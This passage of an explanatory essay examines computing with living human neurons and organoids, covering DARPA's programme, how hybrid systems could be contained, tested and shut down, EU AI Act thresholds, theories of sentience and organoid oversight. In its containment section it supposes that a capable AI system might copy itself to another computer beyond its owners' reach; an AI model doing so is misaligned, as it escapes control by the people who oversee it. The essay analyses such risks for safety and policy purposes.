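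DARPA writes in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2026) that the programme "does not seek to build a brain", that it is unclassified, and that there are no concrete plans yet to pass the results to the armed forces. Teams must discuss the ethics of their approach and update that assessment as they go.

Most of the misuse discussed in the literature is hypothetical. *Ethical Challenges in Organoid Use* cites an argument by Rinaldi and Colotti that someone could test new chemical weapons on brain or lung organoids. This concern is real, but it has little to do with computing, because the tissue would only be a test subject.

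### What would remain without the tissue

One way to test whether a risk comes from the neurons is to imagine replacing them with a program. Penn State's *$12M grant to build animal-inspired sensing for autonomous drones and robots* (2026) describes a US Army project to build a "digital brain" inspired by insects. The digital brain would help drones make decisions where they have no network connection, or where using one would reveal their position. This is close to what DARPA wants, but apparently without any living cells. Concerns about drones choosing their own course without contacting an operator apply to both projects, and the neurons make little difference.

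The same is true of most other harms. If a chatbot that uses neurons to pick its words gave dangerous instructions, the language model would be their source. In the mobile robot that Barros and colleagues imagine, conventional AI enforces the limits that prevent collisions, so a crash caused by a wrong limit would be an ordinary software failure. An intruder on a cloud platform could change the encoder, the decoder or the feedback without touching the cells. The tissue has more effect on how easily people can contain, test and correct the system.

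### Would tissue be easier to contain?

The best safety argument for hybrids is that their neural tissue cannot be copied, because nobody can read out its synapses or write them into another culture. A thief can copy the files of a conventional AI model, and a sufficiently capable system might copy itself to another computer. Nobody could then be sure of having deleted every copy.

However, this protection against copying works only if the tissue is essential. If most of the system's skill is in the decoder, a thief can take the decoder and do without the cells. A thief could also copy a software imitation of the tissue, if a developer had made one. Even where neither shortcut works, another laboratory could follow instructions to make more of the processors. DARPA expects its programme to produce a protocol for "creating and imprinting" a living processor, although following it would take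 months instead of the minutes needed to copy software.

Keeping the tissue in one place also does not limit what a hybrid system can affect. A capable hybrid with an internet connection could send messages or operate machines on another continent while its neurons stayed in Melbourne.

If every action had to wait for a response from the tissue, which can take seconds, a human supervisor would have time to step in. But expensive chips would sit idle during those waits, so a designer would have good reason to let the conventional AI take thousands of steps between uses of the tissue. The hybrid would then act about as fast as any other AI.

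Tissue also needs food, warmth and oxygen, so a hybrid could not hide for long or keep running after its staff had left. A data centre also stops without power and cooling, so the difference is one of degree, and engineers are trying to reduce it. During its drone test, DARPA does not allow feeding the tissue by hand but allows automatic feeding on board. The need for care also creates a hazard. *Biological Engineering* notes that the state of living cells depends strongly on temperature and nutrients. A faulty heater might therefore change how a living controller behaves well before it kills the cells.

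### Would human neurons bring human values?

The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes AI alignment as building systems that are consistent with human values, intentions and goals. *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?*, a forum discussion, raises the possibility that brain organoids could help with this. In a sceptical reply, one commenter says the main problem is being able to aim AI at any goal at all, rather than getting it to understand human values.

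A more basic objection is that neurons do not contain values. Kind people and cruel people have the same types of brain cell. Like language, values depend heavily on upbringing. They also build on inherited drives, such as fear, attachment to a parent and distress at another person's pain, which depend on particular brain regions, hormones and a body. A layer of cortical neurons on a chip has none of these and has had no upbringing.

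In the experiments so far, the software has set the goal. According to the DishBrain researchers' theory, the cultures would have learned to miss if they had received the orderly pulses after misses and the random ones after hits. In Doom, the software rewarded killing, and using human neurons did not change that.

A better version of the argument would start with tissue that had several properly connected brain regions, a real or simulated body, and years of contact with people. Such a system might develop something like human drives, since people develop them in roughly the same way. But its makers would have to get the anatomy, the body and the upbringing right, and they couldn't tell whether they had succeeded just from the fact that the cells were human. Even if they did succeed, the system might not be safe, because people with ordinary human values sometimes lie, seize power and start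 wars, and a capable hybrid might have more power than any of them.

### Testing a system that changes

Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that a controller fails in fewer than one trial in a hundred. About 300 trials without a failure would be enough, because a controller that failed 1% of the time would get through them all with a probability of only

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

This assumes that the last trial tests the same controller as the first. Engineers can ensure that with software by running 300 identical copies at once, but a single culture has to do the trials one after another. In Cortical Labs' navigation study, 30 steps on the faster settings plus a two-minute rest took five minutes, so 300 such trials would take 25 hours. In the Illinois cultures, accuracy was already falling after one or two hours. To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000, the regulator would need about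 30,000 trials, which would take 104 days, more than half the lifetime Cortical Labs claims for its cultures.

Testing a culture can also change the result, because every trial stimulates the tissue and may tire it or alter its synapses. A successful test of one culture also provides little evidence about the next, because cultures grown by the same method are different controllers, unlike copies of a program. When asked whether a team could substitute a backup if its culture deteriorated during a demonstration, DARPA replied that it would decide case by case.

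So far, drift has mostly made cultures worse at their tasks. No culture has shown anything like the more alarming possibility in advanced AI, a system that stays competent while its goals change. But a controller that only gets worse is still dangerous if it is flying a drone. Artificial networks that keep learning can also drift, but their owners can save a tested version and go back to it, which is impossible with tissue. Losing the ability to inspect the system matters less, because engineers can read every weight in a large artificial network and still understand only part of what it does.

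An accident would be harder to investigate too, because replaying the same pulses may not reproduce what the culture did. Barros and colleagues point out that it is difficult to assign responsibility for what the system does when the tissue and the AI have been adapting to each other.

As remedies, they propose aiming for 24 hours of continuous operation, with limits set beforehand on how far performance and responses may drift, and writing a standard specification for each culture, like the datasheet for an electronic component. For comparison with the 24-hour target, they cite game sessions of 20 minutes. The specification would take some groundwork because, according to Schottlender and colleagues, the field still lacks well-defined benchmarks.

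Testers also need to know which part of the system to monitor. DARPA requires evidence that the tissue generates the outputs. But when asked whether the official tests would keep the decoder fixed and replace the tissue with a non-living material, the agency said only that it would provide the test framework later. Without such a control, a team might monitor the neurons for months when the decoder was producing the outputs.

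The most practical protection available now is conventional software around the tissue. It could block any action outside a safe range, send the culture a standard set of pulses every hour, and disconnect it if its responses changed too much. This would work well for a drone that must stay inside a fence, but less well for a hybrid that does things no program can check.

### Switching it off

If a hybrid's tissue might have experiences, killing it could be wrong, and an operator who believed this might hesitate to shut the system down in an emergency. This is hardly a problem today, since laboratories routinely discard cultures. It would be more serious with a capable hybrid than with a program, because a program can be restarted from a saved file but dead tissue can't be revived.

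However, an operator could stop a hybrid without killing it by disconnecting the tissue from everything it controls and continuing to feed the cells. Designers could make this easy by giving life support and control separate switches. If the tissue did have experiences, isolation might also harm it, but people would no longer have to decide within seconds whether to kill it.

### Rules that count operations

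A system containing living cells can still fall under the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count biological or organic systems as "machine-based" if they provide computational capacity. A system must also meet other conditions, such as inferring from its inputs how to generate outputs, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on the Definition of an AI System*.

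The Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models fit tissue less well. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Any figure for neurons depends on how many operations a brain is worth. At 1 exaFLOPS, the estimate behind the millionfold energy claim, a human brain reaches the threshold in

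10²⁵ / 10¹⁸ = 10⁷ seconds

or about 116 days. If the right figure is a thousandth of that, it takes 317 years. A human baby would therefore cross the line before the age of four months or not within a lifetime, depending on the conversion. For a culture of 200,000 neurons, even the higher estimate gives about 136,000 years.

This gap would matter if tissue supplied abilities that normally take a lot of computing to train, but not for a hybrid built around a large language model, because the operations used to train the model on silicon would still count. The Commission can also designate models using criteria such as the number of parameters and the size of the data set, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* notes. Those criteria are also hard to define for tissue. The Commission's power to add benchmarks to the rules is more promising.

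Some hybrids might fall outside this part of the Act. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's indicative test for a general-purpose model is whether it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, images or video. A living drone controller would probably meet neither condition, even if it flew the drone well.

Rules that count advanced chips would also miss living tissue, since a CL1 needs only an ordinary computer. Regulators could instead count neurons or electrodes, or measure the nutrients the cells consume. DARPA has set a target of 10 milliwatt-hours a day for its living processors, based on nutrient consumption and excluding the incubator and electronics. It got this figure by scaling the human brain's energy use down to about two million neurons. An inspector could apply such a measure to any culture,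 but it would show only the amount of active tissue, not its capability. Tests of what a system can do avoid this problem if they are repeated as the tissue changes.

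## Could the tissue have experiences, and what rules govern its use?

A count of active neurons shows little about what a system can do and doesn't show whether the tissue feels anything. Today's cultures and organoids probably feel nothing, but no test can confirm this. The rules for such tissue come mostly from medical research, and few mention computing.

### Responding, learning, acting and feeling

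Claims about "intelligent" tissue often conflate four properties. A culture responds if a pulse makes its cells spike. It learns if experience changes its behaviour. It has agency, by most definitions, if it pursues goals of its own. It is sentient, in the usual sense of the word, if it can feel something, such as pain or pleasure.

A culture's score at Pong, good or bad, is weak evidence about whether it has experiences. Learning does not require feeling. A rat's spinal cord can learn a simple association after surgeons have cut its connection to the brain, and hardly anyone thinks a spinal cord feels pain by itself. Some people with damage to the visual cortex respond to objects they say they cannot see, a condition called blindsight. A patient may also be aware after a brain injury but unable to move, so a lack of visible behaviour doesn't rule out feeling.

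### The dispute over DishBrain's title

The 2022 DishBrain paper, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, defined sentience as "responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes", and counted electrical pulses as sensory impressions. DishBrain meets this definition, but every living cell probably does too, including those of a brain-dead person.

Thirty researchers objected in the same journal, in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They accused the DishBrain team of overselling its results and called its use of such terms unsupported. They also described a "widespread negative reaction from the scientific community" alongside the favourable press.

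Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had meant the word "sentience" to be "deflationary". The free-energy theory behind their experiment gives ordinary words technical meanings, so "surprise", for example, involves no feeling. They added that the preprint had been public since 2021, that comments on it had led them to define sentience clearly in the final version, and that fewer than 9% of responses to the work were negative. They accepted that they had left out some earlier research, and proposed that papers include glossaries until the field agrees on its terms.

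The critics have the better case on the title. A glossary helps readers of the paper, but most people saw only the headline, and The Ethics Blog of Uppsala University observes that only a specialist could follow the intended meaning. The count of negative responses is weak evidence, because people may have welcomed a claim the researchers never meant to make. The team also says it took care to minimise hype, but the press release, Science in Public's *Human brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*, carried the subheading "Live biological neurons show more about how a brain works than AI ever will". An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) liked the experiment and described the neurons' behaviour as simple circuit responses.

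Other scientists still worry about such claims. In November 2025, scientists, ethicists, patient advocates and journalists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the future of neural organoids. The meeting's report, *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), gives claims to have created sentience in organoids as its example of how researchers overstate findings. It warns that such claims damage the whole field's credibility, and blames them on university press offices and researchers seeking funding as well as journalists.

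### A test for agency

Kagan has since tried to define a different term, agency, more exactly. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, a preprint whose authors include the philosopher Julian Savulescu, sort systems into three classes. A Class I system, such as a simple thermostat, reacts to its present input and has no memory. A Class II system has a memory but transforms its inputs by a fixed rule. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes with the system's own activity. Leaving out noise, they write this as

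R(t) = T_t[I(t)]

T_(t+1) = G(T_t, R(t))

I is the input, R is the output, T is the rule that turns I into R, and G determines how each output changes T. The preprint proposes that being a Class III system is necessary but not sufficient for being an agent.

The researchers demonstrated the classes with three simulated devices and tested no living tissue. The first was a thermostat, whose output followed its input instantly. The second was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. Its output lagged behind the input but traced the same loop in every cycle. The third was a memristor that adjusted its own sensitivity, so its loop drifted over time.

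Even a very simple program can belong to Class III. Suppose a program outputs 0 for any negative input and a number g for any positive one, then raises g by a tenth of that output. If g starts at 1, three positive inputs in a row produce 1, 1.1 and 1.21. The program's activity has changed its rule, so the program belongs to Class III, although nobody would call it an agent. The boundary between the classes also depends on how one describes a system. If g counts as part of the program's memory instead of part of its rule, the rule never changes and the program belongs to Class II.

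The test is even less informative for living neurons, because synapses change with use and a culture would therefore pass without any measurement. The preprint lists models of biological neural networks among its Class III examples.

The preprint suits Kagan's company, Cortical Labs. It would let the company say that its cultures meet a condition for agency, which is good for marketing. Under its account, a system also has moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake, only if it has *conscious* agency, so passing the test would not oblige the company to treat its cultures differently. This is no reason to think the argument is wrong, and the other five authors work at universities, but an outsider should apply the test before anyone relies on it.

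Philosophers also disagree about whether agency is the right thing to look for. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) notes that some people might regard even basic agency as enough for moral consideration. For neurons in a dish, treating agency as necessary seems the more serious error, because tissue that could suffer but had no goals and no way to act would fail a test for agency even though its suffering would matter.

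### What the main theories imply

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, links experience to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. An early version measures this as

φ = information from the whole − information from the parts

"Information" here means how much the present state reveals about the state a moment earlier. In a simple example, two neurons, A and B, are each either on or off, and each copies the other's previous state. If A is now on and B is off, then B must have been on and A off. The pair's present state identifies one of four possible earlier states, which is 2 bits of information. But A's present state alone reveals nothing about A's own past, and the same is true of B, so φ = 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If each neuron copied its own previous state instead, each would reveal one bit about its own past, and φ would be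 2 − 2 = 0.

Neurons in a culture form loops, so φ is almost certainly above zero. On this theory, a culture might have a trace of experience even when it has no task and receives no input. Critics think it absurd to credit such simple circuits with any experience at all. Nor can anyone calculate φ for a real culture. Just to find the best way to divide the signals from 60 electrodes into two groups, a program would have to compare

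2⁵⁹ − 1 ≈ 580,000,000,000,000,000

possible divisions, and the electrodes pick up only a small part of what the neurons do.

Doctors have a more practical measure for unresponsive patients, the perturbational complexity index. They stimulate the brain with a pulse and calculate how far a computer can compress the recorded response. A varied response that spreads widely is hard to compress and suggests awareness. Researchers could test a culture the same way with an electrode array, and one whose cells all fire together would score low. Kagan and colleagues point out that a system could change its score by responding at random. Doctors can check the index against people who later say whether they were aware, but researchers can't check it this way for a culture.

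Global workspace theory, developed by Bernard Baars and Stanislas Dehaene among others, gives a clearer answer. It holds that a brain contains many specialised processes, for vision, memory, planning and so on, and that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all of them at once. A culture has no specialised processes to receive a broadcast, although a burst of activity across the whole culture looks a little like one. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect experience in present tissue. But it concerns how a system is organised rather than what it is made of, so a hybrid system might have a workspace mostly in its software, with the neurons as one component among many.

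A third group of theories ties experience to the body and to the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord. The neuroscientists Bjorn Merker, Jaak Panksepp and Mark Solms argued that experience arises in the upper brainstem, which helps an animal keep track of its needs and decide which is most urgent. Most cultures and organoids contain only tissue like that of the cortex or hippocampus, so on this view they have no experience. The paddle in Pong is like a simple body for the neurons, but it doesn't need food and can't be injured. In a CL1, pumps and heaters keep the cells alive, and nothing the neurons do in the game affects the pumps or heaters.

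The best reasons to think that today's tissue has no experiences come from neuroscience and medicine. Even scientists who locate experience in the cortex usually think that it can't start without the brainstem. Doctors in many countries declare a person dead if the brainstem has permanently stopped working, however much of the cortex is still alive. And for decades, neuroscientists have kept slices of cortex alive without anyone worrying that the slices were suffering.

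Small size is a much worse reason for doubting that the tissue could have experiences. Many scientists now think bees may be sentient, and the largest organoids have more neurons than a bee.

None of these theories settles the matter, because scientists developed them by studying people and animals with complete brains. A healthy person has a cortex, a brainstem, a body and a great deal of integration all at once, so it is hard to tell which are essential. An organoid has some of these features without the others, and it can't report what it feels. *Neural organoids*, a philosophical paper on the possibility of sentience, argues that current organoids lack the structure most of these theories assume, which makes existing measures unreliable for them.

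Some results are still a reason to keep checking organoids for signs of experience. In 2019, Trujillo and colleagues reported weekly recordings of electrical activity in cortical organoids over ten months. They trained a program to estimate the age of premature babies from their brain waves, and it could also estimate the age of organoids older than 25 weeks better than chance. This shows that activity in isolated tissue can develop in some of the same ways as activity in a baby's brain. It does not make the two equivalent, because the program needed only a few similarities.

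### Birch's proposal

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thinks governments should stop waiting for an answer. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2025), a summary of his 2024 book, he suggests asking whether a system is "a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither". A system is a sentience candidate if there is a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and enough evidence to work out what might harm the system and how to prevent that.

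Birch proposes a "brainstem rule". An organoid of any size becomes a candidate for sentience if it grows or connects to a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. A mouse brainstem joined to a human organoid would count, and so would an artificial substitute that did the same job.

The artificial substitute matters most for computing because engineers already use software to regulate living tissue. In Illinois, for example, a faint rhythmic light kept the cultures' bursts synchronized. Unlike a brainstem, the light didn't track needs or produce sleep. But an engineer who wanted a more stable processor might add such functions one at a time, without intending to make anything sentient.

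The rule is sensible because people with very different theories can accept it. But Birch acknowledges that tissue might also qualify as a candidate in ways the rule doesn't cover. If integrated information theory is right, tissue with no brainstem could already have experiences.

Some philosophers have looked for a threshold in human development instead. In 2019, Julian Koplin and Savulescu argued that organoids need no extra regulation until they resemble the brain of a 20-week fetus. Birch would treat fetuses as sentience candidates from about 12 weeks, but he considers such estimates too uncertain to guide rules for organoids. Vijakumaran and colleagues compare the most developed organoids to the early second trimester, between 12 and 20 weeks, so the two figures would give different results today. Judged by the maturity of their individual neurons, Paola Arlotta's oldest organoids at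 Harvard passed both limits long ago, but none has the structure of a fetal brain.

### What precautions would involve

If experience became a realistic possibility, stimulation used as punishment should be the first thing to restrict. DishBrain cultures received four seconds of random pulses after every miss. They played about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so they spent roughly

69 × 4 = 276 seconds

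or almost a quarter of the session, receiving the kind of input that the theory says they should avoid. There is no evidence that it hurt them. The tissue has no pain receptors, and a network can move away from a state without disliking it. But if the tissue could feel anything, this is where one would expect harm.

The cultures did worse when silence replaced the punishing pulses, so a ban on these pulses would reduce performance. Researchers could look for training methods that use pulses only after success, or limit the number of punishing pulses per day.

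A size limit would be easy to enforce but would target the wrong property. A cap of a million neurons, for example, would stop work on the largest cortical organoids but permit work on a much smaller organoid with a working brainstem. It would be better to limit particular combinations of tissue and use size only as a reason for closer inspection.

To monitor organoids, participants at the 2025 Asilomar Conference suggested comparing them with simple animals that show signs of sentience. They also suggested tracking sustained rhythmic activity, responses to stimuli and any sign that the tissue represents its own internal state. Certain combinations of size, complexity and function would then trigger a compulsory ethical review.

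A closed loop also makes some behavioural tests possible. In 2021, Robyn Crook found that octopuses avoided a chamber where they had received an injection of acid, and came to prefer one where they had received a local anaesthetic after the acid. Researchers could run a similar test by letting a culture steer towards or away from random pulses, with and without a painkiller. The result would be hard to interpret, because such drugs can directly change how neurons fire, and the decoder might turn that change into different steering without any change in feeling.

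Before an experiment begins, a stopping rule should specify which result would end it and what would happen to the tissue. Staff could switch off the stimulation at once and then, if necessary, add drugs that suppress firing, as the Yale researchers did with their pig brains. A committee could then decide whether to keep the tissue alive. Without such a rule, the people who had just spent months growing the tissue would make the decision.

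Birch and Browning (2020), in *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle*, proposed proportionate measures once an organoid shows neurological warning signs. They favoured regulating such organoids under the laws that govern animal experiments. Researchers would then have to show that the likely benefits justified the risk of suffering, and that simpler tissue could not answer the same question. Birch also thinks a ban on particular types of organoid might be justified, but not a ban on the whole field.

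### Would caution delay medical research?

The strongest objection to precautions comes from people with serious illnesses and their families. Conditions such as Rett syndrome and severe autism have few effective treatments, and these families see hope in organoids. Sergiu Pașca, the Stanford neuroscientist who co-organised the Asilomar meeting, says in Stanford Medicine's *Considering assembloids and organoids* that patient advocates at the meeting made the urgency clear. They did not want research to slow down, but also wanted enough oversight to prevent a scandal that might stop it.

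Too much caution could also harm animals. If rules made organoid experiments very difficult, some scientists would go back to using mice, which certainly can suffer. *Neural organoids* adds that the case for precaution depends on what people mean by "possible", and opposes restrictions at this stage.

These are good arguments against broad restrictions on present organoids. They are much weaker against targeted rules, since most medical work does not need tissue with a functioning brainstem or thousands of punishing pulses. They also do little to justify purely commercial computing, because a company using neurons to play Doom can't point to patients who might benefit, as a laboratory testing an epilepsy drug can.

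### The rules as they stand

The most influential rules are the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a professional body. They sort research into categories, ranging from work that only has to be reported, through work that needs specialist review, to work that is prohibited. Organoid work in a dish only has to be reported, however complex the organoid is. The provisions on organoids date from 2021 and do not fully cover assembloids, which are several organoids joined into one working structure. In Michigan Public's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026), the bioethicist Insoo Hyun, who helped write the section on organoids, recalls a "let's wait and see attitude" and says the technology became concerning "rather quickly".

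The guidelines are not legally binding. Researchers follow them because funders require or encourage compliance and journals check for it. A company that funds its own research and does not publish it faces neither pressure.

In the United States, separate committees review research on human subjects and research on animals. Stanford law professor Hank Greely says in *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation* (The Scientist, 2025) that neural organoids are "neither". Some universities also have committees for stem-cell research, but these review one proposal at a time and cannot follow the field as a whole. No central register shows how much neural organoid research is being done.

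Animal law has similar limits. In the UK, scientists need a licence for experiments that may cause suffering to protected animals. Since 2022, a separate law has also recognised octopuses and crabs as sentient. Neither law covers a human organoid in a dish. If researchers transplant the organoid into a rat, the rat is protected. But committees usually assume they know what a rat can feel, and the human tissue might change what this rat can feel.

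Remote access also complicates oversight. A researcher in Bristol can run an experiment on an organoid in Switzerland without handling a cell. The researcher's university might see nothing to review, while the company hosting the tissue might regard the experiment as the customer's responsibility. The Asilomar report notes that oversight is largely national and that no international body systematically monitors the field.

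### What donors agree to

Every human cell culture starts with cells from a donor. Donors often give broad consent, which allows researchers to use their cells in studies that nobody has planned yet. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, discussed the problems with this approach at the Asilomar meeting, according to The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics*.

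Computing stretches broad consent further than most medical uses do. A person who gave blood to help research on disease might be surprised that a company rents out neurons made from it for $300 a week. The Asilomar report suggests that some donors might object to "human-machine hybrids" on religious or moral grounds, or feel that computing offends the dignity of human tissue. A reprogrammed skin or blood cell carries the donor's genes but nothing the donor's brain has learned, so an organoid can't keep the donor's memories, though some donors might worry that it does.

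Participants did not agree on a solution. Asking permission for every experiment would burden donors and researchers. A reasonable compromise would be a consent form with separate choices for brain tissue, transplants into animals and commercial computing. Companies should offer these choices before they create a cell line, because stem cells can multiply almost indefinitely and one donor's cells could end up in thousands of machines. It would then be very difficult to withdraw them all.

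### Asilomar and 2026

The Asilomar meeting grew out of doubts about who should write the rules. Greely and 16 colleagues met in 2024 to draft recommendations, but The Scientist reports that they questioned whether they had the knowledge or legitimacy to do so. In November 2025 they published *The need for a global effort* in *Science*, calling for a continuing international process to monitor and guide the field. About 70 people met that month at Asilomar, where scientists had drawn up safety guidelines for recombinant DNA 50 years earlier.

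The researchers at the conference made no binding decisions. According to The Transmitter, they agreed that organoids and assembloids were still too simple to require immediate action. Computing with the tissue attracted "both fascination and concern", according to the conference report, and sceptics asked whether it had a clear use. Participants also asked what moral status a sophisticated combination of organoid and AI would have, and how people should think about creating and destroying neural tissue just to compute with it.

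The report, published in September 2026, recommends a two-to-three-year process to produce draft guidelines, a system for monitoring the field and a plan for a permanent organisation. Even if this work began immediately, it would probably not finish before late 2028.

Most of the working groups preferred guidance to binding regulation and suggested that journals, funders and professional societies could encourage people to follow it. That might work well for universities, but it would have much less influence on companies that sell computing time. The report's call to involve more of industry is therefore especially important for this field.
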